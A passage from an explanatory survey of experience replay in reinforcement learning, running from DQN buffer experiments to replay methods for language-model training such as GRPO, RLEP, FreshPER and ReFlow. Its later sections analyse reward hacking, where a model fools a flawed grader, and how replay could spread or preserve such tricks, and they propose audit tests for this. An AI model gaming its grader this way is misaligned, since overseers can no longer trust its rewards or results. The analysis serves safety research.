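In a more extreme test, Nikishin and colleagues let an agent collect just 100 transitions, then made 100,000 updates on them before resuming normal training. Even with batches of only 32, that would mean replaying each transition 32,000 times, compared with 8 times in DQN. The agent never recovered, even after collecting and training on almost a million new transitions. By the end, the first 100 made up about 0.01% of the buffer. An auditor who checked only the buffer's current contents would miss their influence, but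 could find it in a log of replay counts.

This suggests that, besides the buffer and the current policy, behaviour can depend on past updates from data that is now rare or absent in the buffer and that the current policy would no longer produce.

To remedy this, Nikishin and colleagues periodically erased part of the network but kept the buffer. The table gives the average score across tasks after dropping the best and worst quarter of runs. The two benchmarks use different scales.

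| Agent and benchmark | Sampling | Part erased | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Prioritized | Last layer | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated control | Uniform | Whole network | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated control from images | Uniform | Last 3 of 7 layers | 569 | 762 |

The SAC result is the best evidence here for the influence of the buffer. Every 200,000 steps, the agent lost everything its network had learned. On a running task it had already mastered, it regained its earlier performance within a few thousand steps. Periodically emptying the buffer badly hurt performance. The stored data was enough to rebuild the behaviour quickly, at least when the agent could also act again and correct its mistakes.

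This is compatible with the failure of passive agents. A buffer can supply most of the information an agent needs, while a modest amount of new experience corrects the network's estimates.

SPR, in the first row, already used prioritized replay, and resets still raised its score by 26%. Prioritization evidently didn't remove the agent's dependence on early experience. Nikishin and colleagues suggest it could reduce that dependence, but the experiment can't show whether it did because it didn't include a version of SPR with uniform replay.

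Frequent replay makes the network's history more important. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that top agents now commonly make 4 or more updates per environment step. With batches of 32, that means at least 128 replays per transition. The paper cites studies in which much more replay made learning more efficient without lowering performance. Nikishin and colleagues found that resets improved SPR by more than 40% at 4 updates per step and SAC by more than 100% at 32, which suggests that agents may need some protection against overfitting to benefit from this much replay.

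### Changing the size and age of the buffer

Fedus and colleagues separately varied the number of transitions in the buffer and the age of the oldest policy that generated them. They used a version of Rainbow with prioritized replay on 14 Atari games, with three seeds per game. The table gives the median change in performance from the standard setting, in which the buffer holds a million transitions and the oldest policy is 250,000 updates old.

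| Age of the oldest policy, in updates | 1 million transitions | 10 million transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | −77.4% | −54.6% |
| 2.5 million | −56.8% | +28.7% |
| 250,000 | 0% | +18.3% |
| 25,000 | +16.9% | not tested |

In the first column, newer data goes with better performance. For the gain of 16.9%, Fedus and colleagues report 25th and 75th percentiles of 14.5% and 18.6%, so it is fairly consistent by that measure. But the agents with newer data also collected more experience. Every agent made the same number of updates, so the only way to keep the data in a fixed-size buffer newer was to collect more experience between updates. The agent in the bottom row took 40 steps per update instead of 4, so it saw ten times as much of the game. Its better score may have come from the extra experience rather than from the age of the data.

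The second column contains an exception: with 10 million transitions, reducing the age from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates lowered the median, because performance dropped sharply in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Rewards are very rare in both games, and agents that trained only on data from recent policies didn't seem to find them. Data from an older policy can therefore be valuable if that policy reached something the current one doesn't.

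Designers who enlarge a buffer usually leave the number of updates per step unchanged. Enlarging it this way from 1 million to 10 million transitions improved Rainbow by 28.7% but DQN by only 0.1%. Fedus and colleagues traced the difference to multi-step targets. Rainbow gained nothing from the larger buffer without them, but it still improved without prioritized replay. Adding prioritization to DQN didn't help it use the larger buffer either, which is surprising because prioritization is supposed to pick useful experience out of a large store.

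Very small buffers can also hurt performance. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) tested capacities from 500 transitions to 250,000, which was enough to keep everything the agent experienced. With 4 updates per step, buffers of 500 and 1,000 gave the worst and least certain results. These buffers contain almost entirely recent behaviour, and the paper suggests that their transitions are too similar for stable training.

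All of these experiments measured scores, so they show that the buffer affects how well an agent plays, but not whether the agent still behaves like its older versions. Testing that would require a swap test that counts particular actions.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Stored data can sometimes influence behaviour more than the rewards attached to it. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents on fixed datasets without letting them act during training. For each dataset, they compared the true rewards with three wrong versions: zero for every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They used five algorithms and ten random seeds per setting.

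On some datasets, agents trained with wrong rewards performed well. In Hopper, where the robot should move forward quickly without falling, they often kept the robot upright for longer and did better than the policy that had collected the data. In a few cases they beat agents trained with the true rewards.

Li and colleagues attribute this to cautious algorithms and one-sided data. Many algorithms that learn from fixed datasets are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to anything the data doesn't cover. In effect, such an agent maximizes its reward under the constraint that it stays within the data for as long as possible. When a Hopper robot falls, the recording ends, so long recordings show robots that stayed upright. An agent that tries to stay within the data therefore tries to stay upright, whatever its rewards are.

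A small grid world with a key and a pool of lava makes the mechanism clearer. Recordings stop early if the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic agent learned the same policy of going to the key with all three wrong rewards. An agent that only imitated the recorded actions failed.

The effect disappeared when the data was less one-sided. All recordings of HalfCheetah, another running robot, last 1,000 steps regardless of how well it runs, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better there than imitation. On the Hopper and Walker2d datasets that mix data from many policies, these agents generally did worse than agents with true rewards. Those datasets are the most similar to a replay buffer, so in ordinary replay the data probably matters less relative to the reward than the main result suggests.

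Ordinary DQN isn't pessimistic either. If all its stored rewards were zero, a fully trained table would contain a value of zero for every stored action, and the agent would have no reason to favour the actions in its data. Prioritizing replay by TD error wouldn't change this.

The method is still useful for an audit. An experimenter can train one agent on the buffer with true rewards and others with wrong ones, then compare their behaviour. Li and colleagues propose a score for this:

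best possible return / (best possible return − lowest return with wrong rewards)

If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong-reward agent reaches 80, the score is 5, but if that agent reaches 0, the score is 1. A high score means that good behaviour comes largely from the data and the algorithm's caution, so it gives little information about how well the agent learns from reward.

In a preliminary experiment, they also changed behaviour by removing every transition that carried a safety penalty and training two pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The agents did about as well as the best specialized safety methods and mostly avoided penalties, except in one group of tasks. This suggests that leaving data out of the buffer can affect a pessimistic agent's behaviour as much as the reward does.

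### Does replay reinforce the computation that chose the action?

The experiments concern what an agent does, while *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes a claim, supported by argument rather than experiment, about what reward changes inside the agent. The essay proposes thinking of reward as a "cognition-updater" that strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a trash can. As the agent does this, its network is probably processing the trash and the can, so the reward strengthens those computations and need not create a desire for the button. Turner thinks an agent would most directly become a reward-seeker if reward already motivated its decisions and training strengthened that motive.

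The claim fits most naturally when an agent trains on an action immediately, because the update then changes the network that chose the action. With replay, the agent may have put the trash away 200,000 steps ago, and the update changes only the current network.

For a given stored transition, DQN therefore makes the same update whether the older network recognized the trash, pursued the button or had its choice replaced by the exploration rule. The update may even lower the estimated value of the stored action. The claim therefore isn't literally true of value-based replay.

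A defender of Turner can reply that the old and new networks are often similar. If the present network still recognizes trash in the same way, replaying a success strengthens many of the same features. DQN also chooses actions by comparing value estimates, so changing an estimate changes part of the computation that selects the next action. On this reading, replay strengthens or weakens the present network's computations about a past action, and prioritized replay does so most often where those computations give the worst predictions. The studies above didn't measure how much of the older network's computation remains in the present one.

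Others reject the claim more broadly. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward to be the optimization target for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The theorem about the buffer's decision problem supports this in one sense. Tabular Q-learning with unlimited training finds the policy with the highest discounted reward in that problem, whatever the policies that filled the buffer were computing.

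However, the theorem describes what training maximizes, while Turner's claim is about what the trained agent pursues. A table can lead an agent to put away trash in every state without representing the button. Deep networks also don't reliably converge to the theorem's solution. In Nikishin and colleagues' experiments, early updates affected behaviour long afterward, which fits Turner's emphasis on the history of updates better than the view that only the final buffer matters.

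The passive Atari agents failed to learn from rewards for actions that another network chose. This fits Turner's view that a reward has a special link to the computation that chose the rewarded action, but gaps in the data could also explain the failure. Mixing in the agent's own experience filled those gaps and restored the link at the same time, so this result can't separate the two explanations.

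A direct test would use two policies that both put away trash, one by heading for the trash can and the other by heading for the button, which always sits next to the can during data collection. The experimenter would fill one buffer from each policy, match the states and actions in the two buffers, train a new network on each, and then move the button to the other side of the room. If both new agents went to the same place, the difference between the older policies' targets would not have affected where the new agents went. If they went to different places, the experimenter should first look for differences between the buffers that the matching missed, since DQN can learn about the older policies only from the stored data.

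## Replay when training language models

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually keep no replay buffer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training program uses them to update the model and then discards them. Since 2025, several research groups have stored these answers and trained on them again, mainly to save computing time. A language model trained this way learns the probabilities of its actions, not their values, so repeating an answer has different effects from repeating a transition in DQN.

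### Why most training discards its data

The policy here is the language model. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A complete answer is called a rollout. If the model uses tools, the rollout also includes the results they return.

Reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods, which work less well with old data than Q-learning does. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* shows that n old rollouts, reweighted to match the new policy, are worth at most n · e^(−D) fresh ones, where D is the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one.

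This limit is strict for long answers because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.003 per token comes to 3 over 1,000 tokens, which makes 100 old rollouts worth at most 5 fresh ones.

The argument for storing rollouts anyway is that they take so long to produce. Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) write in *ReFlow* that generation takes around 80% of total training time. Tool use adds to the work. If a model learning to answer questions with a search engine makes 8 attempts at each of 128 prompts, with up to 5 searches per attempt, one round of training can require up to 5,120 searches. Standard training uses the rollouts for one round of updates and then deletes them.

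### How GRPO uses an answer

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for training models to reason, compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of eight answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

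A second part of the algorithm limits how far a rollout can move the model. For each token, the program computes the ratio ρ between the token's present probability and its probability when the model wrote it. It then maximizes

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ) · A)

where clip(ρ) keeps the ratio within a fixed range. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, use a range from 0.8 to 1.28. If a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.5, that answer stops pushing the probability up once it reaches 0.64. A wrong answer stops pushing it down at 0.40.

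Clipping thus limits how far a replayed rollout can push a token's probability, while the simple policy-gradient update has no such limit. But clipping doesn't limit the push against a token from a wrong answer if that token has become more likely since the model wrote it. If it is now five times as likely, the ratio is 5 and the push is five times as strong. Yoo and colleagues add a separate limit of 10 for such cases. Other rollouts that contain the same token can also move its probability past the point where the first one stopped.

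### What priority by advantage repeats

The natural counterpart of TD-error priority is the absolute advantage, |A|. For a group of eight answers with rewards of 0 or 1, it depends only on how many are correct:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
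| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The rarer outcome always has the higher priority. One success among seven failures and one failure among seven successes both get a priority of 2.65, so the rule repeats them equally often. Replaying the success makes the successful answer more likely, and replaying the failure makes the failed one less likely.

In practice, the highest priorities can still go almost entirely to successes, because the model usually fails. Before training Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, Yoo and colleagues had it answer 5,000 training prompts eight times each. It got exactly one answer right on 19% of the prompts and exactly seven right on 0.2%, so among the groups of eight answers with the highest priority, the rare answer was the correct one in 99%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 86%. As a model improves, more of its groups contain a rare failure, and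 the same rule begins to repeat failures.

Their method runs in four steps:

1. The model writes 8 answers to each of 256 prompts. The program drops groups in which all rewards are equal, which leaves about 1,000 of the 2,048 rollouts for the 4-billion-parameter model.
2. It draws half as many stored rollouts from the buffer, with probability proportional to |A|^0.5.
3. It trains the model on the fresh and the stored rollouts together.
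4. It stores the fresh rollouts and deletes those more than 10 training steps old.

The program draws one rollout from the buffer for every two it adds, so each rollout is replayed 0.5 times on average, compared with 8 times for a transition in DQN. At the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates before training, when one success occurs alongside seven failures, the success would be replayed about 0.9 times and each failure about 0.35 times.

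The small difference still changes the direction of the average update. In a fresh group, the advantages sum to 0. When a group with one success is replayed, that success makes up 27% of the draws instead of 12.5%, so the average advantage is +0.45. For a group with one failure, it is −0.45. Yoo and colleagues deliberately omit importance-sampling weights, because full correction would cancel the emphasis on rare outcomes that the buffer is meant to provide.

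A stored advantage also can't be refreshed the way a TD error can, because that would require generating the whole group of responses again. Suppose the model now solves a prompt seven times out of eight. A new success has an advantage of 0.38, but a success stored when it was the only one in its group still has an advantage of 2.65. The age limit keeps such outdated values from accumulating.

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems over three training runs. The uniform version draws the entire batch, in whole groups, from a pool of fresh and stored rollouts.

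| Model size (parameters) | GRPO without replay | Uniform replay from a mixed pool | Advantage priority with all fresh rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.2% | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| 4 billion | 27.8% | 26.9% | 29.4% |

The largest gain, 1.7 percentage points, is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.25 points between that method's runs. The gain is clearer in the share of problems the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts, which rose from 42.0% to 48.9%. In a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model and a smaller batch, average accuracy was almost the same with replay (30.0%) as without it (29.8%).

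A control experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter model separates the effect of priority from the effect of extra training. When the program added the same number of stored rollouts but picked them uniformly, the model's accuracy was 16.2% and it solved 29.0% of problems at least once, compared with 16.6% and 32.4% for advantage priority. Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 1 lowered the advantage-priority scores to 16.0% and 27.4%. Each result comes from one run, but they suggest that only mild prioritization helps.

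### Replaying only successes

Other methods favor correct answers by design, like the reward-based rules for value-based agents. In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 400 steps in the ordinary way. They had the trained model write 64 answers to each question and kept the correct ones for questions that had at least two. Then they started again from the original model, using groups of 16 fresh answers and 2 stored correct ones, and computed the advantages over all 18.

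The stored answers matter most where the model still fails. If all 16 fresh answers are wrong, ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from the question. Adding two stored successes to the group gives each success an advantage of +2.83 and each failure −0.35. If 8 of the 16 fresh answers are right, the stored successes have an advantage of +0.89. If all 16 are right, they have no effect. The fixed share of successes stops affecting training on a question once the model consistently answers it correctly, unlike the fixed share of rewarded transitions in a DQN-style buffer.

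The second run matched the first run's best score on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, after 135 steps instead of 380. The best score rose from 38.2% to 39.9% on AIME 2024, from 19.8% to 22.3% on AIME 2025, and from 77.0% to 82.2% on AMC 2023, another competition. The 135 steps don't include the first run or the 64 answers per question, so the whole procedure takes more computing time than ordinary training.

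Zhang and colleagues also tried replaying failures along with successes and found no measurable improvement. They suggest that models make too many different mistakes for old errors to be useful to a new policy. But their stored failures came from a finished model, while those in Yoo and colleagues' buffer were at most 10 steps old. The result therefore doesn't show that recent failures are useless.

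In its experiments, the freshness-aware method, FreshPER, uses the absolute value of the reward as its base priority, so rewards of −1 and +1 get the same base priority. If failures earn 0 and successes earn 1, the formula implies that failures would have a priority near 0 and almost all replayed answers would be successes. Because a stored answer's reward never changes, an early success would keep its full priority even after the model had learned it well, unless another rule lowered that priority.

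### How old a rollout can be

FreshPER solves this problem by multiplying each rollout's priority by e^(−age/τ). With the default τ of 500 steps, the priority halves every 347 steps. The exponential form comes from a limit on the value of old rollouts and the assumption that the policy drifts at a constant rate.

| Task | No replay | Reward priority | Reward priority with age decay |
|---|---|---|---|
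| Answering questions with a search tool | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME maths problems | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (−1 to +3) | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| FrozenLake, shown as images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

These are the highest scores each run reached, and the listed settings include only one random seed. The two replay methods also differ in more than age decay, since standard prioritized replay used importance-sampling weights (β = 0.4) and FreshPER did not.

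A test on Sokoban gives cleaner evidence because only τ changed. The best score was 2.30 at τ = 500, 1.50 at τ = 1,000 and −0.90 at τ = 1,500. But priority decays slowly at all three settings. If age counts training steps, the oldest rollouts in a 400-step run keep 45%, 67% and 77% of their original priority. Such modest differences seem unlikely to separate success from complete failure, so the result needs repeating with more seeds. On a text version of FrozenLake, τ = 1,000 did best and τ = 500 did worst.

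A hard limit on the age of replayed data is easier to interpret. When Yoo and colleagues raised the limit from 10 steps to 60, average accuracy fell from 16.6% to 15.3%, and the share of problems solved at least once fell from 32.4% to 26.7%. With a limit of one step, average accuracy was nearly the same as with 10, but the model solved only 29.6% of problems at least once. Even at 60 steps, the program clipped fewer than 1% of the ratios for replayed tokens, which was too few to protect the model from old data.

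Keeping fresh data in every batch mattered even more for the largest model in that comparison. With the same priority rule and age limit, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 23.5% accuracy when the whole batch came from a mixed pool, compared with 26.7% without replay. The model seems to need answers from its current policy to correct its mistakes, much like the passive Atari agents, which recovered when they generated part of their training data themselves.

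For replay, ReFlow keeps only rollouts from the two latest versions of the model. At most half of each batch can be replayed data, and each replayed rollout has half the weight of a new one, so replay contributes at most a third of the update if the rollouts are equally long. ReFlow picks which rollouts to replay at random, so replay reduces the need for new rollouts but doesn't favor successful or surprising ones.

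Tian and colleagues also calculate how much influence replay should have. A larger share of replayed data averages out more noise but adds bias, because the data comes from an older policy. If the noise in the fresh and replayed gradients has variance v_F and v_R, and the bias is at most Δ, the best share for replay is

v_F / (v_F + v_R + Δ²)

up to the fraction of the batch that is replayed. If both variances are 1, the best share is a half without bias, a third at Δ = 1 and about 9% at Δ = 3. On this model some replay always helps, but only if the errors in the two gradients are uncorrelated. That is doubtful when the replayed answers have already helped to shape the current model.

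In tests on up to 128 processors, ReFlow handled 1.07 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as other training systems. This measure overstates the benefit of replay because it counts replayed tokens as work done. Tian and colleagues also report that training rewards reached similar levels in less time, which is better evidence that ReFlow speeds up training. Part of the speedup comes from ReFlow's scheduling, which moves processors between writing answers and training. Simply reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's rollouts slowed learning and lowered final performance.

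### When the rare answer fools the grader

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. A program might pass its tests by detecting them, or an answer might contain a phrase that a flawed grader accepts. GRPO computes the advantage from the reward alone. If the grader wrongly accepts one answer in eight and rejects the other seven, the accepted answer's advantage is +2.65, the same as if it were correct. The formula therefore implies that prioritizing replay by advantage would repeat both kinds of answer equally often, though this is an inference, not an experimental result.

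If the trick spread to seven answers out of eight, the same arithmetic would give each of them an advantage of only +0.38, so the program would replay them less. The eighth answer, which doesn't use the trick and fails, would have the highest priority. Replaying it would make it less likely, even if it was an honest attempt. Advantage priority could thus speed up reward hacking, at first by repeating the trick and later by repeatedly penalizing the alternative.

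The buffer's design affects how long a trick that succeeded once by luck keeps influencing training. With an age limit of 10 steps, the trick soon leaves the buffer unless the model produces it again. In RLEP, an answer the checker wrongly accepted could stay in the pool for the entire second run. FreshPER would gradually lower such an answer's priority.

Yoo and colleagues tested their method only on maths problems with an automatic answer checker. They leave open whether it works with learned reward models, which are often easier to fool. A developer who uses replay with a learned reward model can log the replay counts and have a stricter grader check the most repeated answers. If replay speeds up the spread of a trick that fools the reward model, the trick should show up earlier in a run with replay than in a run without it that trains on the same number of tokens.

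### Rebuilding a trained model from its rollouts

Stored rollouts can contain most of what a model learned, even without their rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps and saved all 4,096 rollouts from each step. They used MaxRL, a method related to GRPO that divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation, so a single success among eight rollouts has an advantage of 7.

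They then trained a fresh copy of the original model to predict the saved answers, one update per batch, in the order the first model had written them. This is ordinary supervised learning (maximum likelihood training). The copy received no rewards, and the program treated correct and incorrect answers alike.

The copy's scores stayed close to the first model's during training, with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points across four benchmarks. The next table shows the gap at the end, averaged over several versions of the test that allow between 1 and 32 attempts per problem. It includes a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, after 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning.

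| Model and benchmark | Gap before training | After training on the last batches only | After training on the whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 7.9 points | 0.7 (1 batch) | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 4.2 points | 0.8 (1 batch) | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, logic puzzles | 71.9 points | 0.9 (1 batch) | 0.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M, school maths | 22.6 points | 0.9 (50 batches) | 0.3 |

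For the Qwen model, training the copy on only the last of 1,000 batches was nearly enough, with 200 repetitions for the maths benchmarks and 500 for the puzzles. SmolLM2 needed more variety, and its gap was still 5.2 points after training on a single batch. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the work in reinforcement learning goes into finding a better way to answer, and that learning it from examples afterward takes much less.

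#### Why replaying the original updates fails

The copy did much worse when Sheng and colleagues gave it the rewards and repeated the original reinforcement-learning updates on the saved answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose at first, then fell to almost zero by step 100. With a correction for the difference between the two policies, the copy kept up until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

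A model with a separate score for each possible answer shows what goes wrong. Suppose the first model gives the right answer half the time, so the average reward is 0.5. The basic policy-gradient update pushes up the score of the right answer by

(probability under the first model) × (reward − average reward) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Suppose the first model gives the right answer 50% of the time and the copy now gives it 90% of the time. Replay still pushes the copy toward that answer by 0.25, while training on its own answers would push by only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Supervised learning pushes by the difference between the two models' probabilities, 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which pulls the copy back toward the first model.

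Supervised learning corrects a small discrepancy between the models, but replaying the original updates does not. Sheng and colleagues show that subtracting the average reward adds a push away from the policy that wrote the answers. This push vanishes when the policy being trained is identical to that one, but in a neural network it can enlarge a small difference with every update.

#### The latest data decides

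The order of the batches affected the result. When the copy trained on the archive backward, its score on MATH-500 rose from 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, close to the first model's final score. As it moved on to older batches, the score fell back to about 57%. Random order gave a result in between.

This works like a buffer-swap test. A network that scored 70% was then trained on answers from a model that scored 57%, and its behaviour became more like those answers. But in supervised learning the network learns to copy all its training answers, including the wrong ones, so the result doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, where replaying a wrong answer makes that answer less likely.

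Training only on a model's successes reproduces the original model less fully than training on all its outputs. In an image-classification version of the experiment, a model trained only on correct guesses fell up to 4.6 percentage points behind the original when both had many attempts per image. A model trained on all guesses was about 4 points behind on the first attempt, but within 1 point from 16 attempts onward. The incorrect guesses evidently carry information about the range of answers the original model gives, and replaying only successes loses that information.

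#### What the data can carry

A model with 0.6 billion parameters also learned from the 1.7-billion-parameter model's archived rollouts. On two maths benchmarks, it scored about as well as when it learned from new answers by the fully trained model. In another test, one copy trained alternately on the last batch from a maths specialist and the last batch from a puzzle specialist. On a single attempt, it matched the maths specialist's average of 46.4% and scored 68.3% on the puzzles, compared with the puzzle specialist's 69.7%.

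These experiments are strong evidence that stored answers can transfer an ability without the weights or rewards that produced it. The rewards still matter indirectly, because they shaped the model that wrote the answers. The evidence on other dispositions is weaker, since the benchmarks measure only whether answers are correct. On the school maths problems, the copy's token probabilities also stayed close to the first model's, which suggests it learned more than the final answers.

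If the first model had learned to fool its grader, a copy trained on its late rollouts would probably learn to do so too. Deleting the rewards wouldn't prevent this, because the copy's training doesn't use them. An experimenter could check by training one copy on the whole last batch and another on the same batch without the answers that use the trick. If only the copy trained on the whole batch uses the trick, it learned it from those answers. If both do, the trick can also be learned from the remaining answers, where it is less obvious, and filtering out the visible cases isn't enough.
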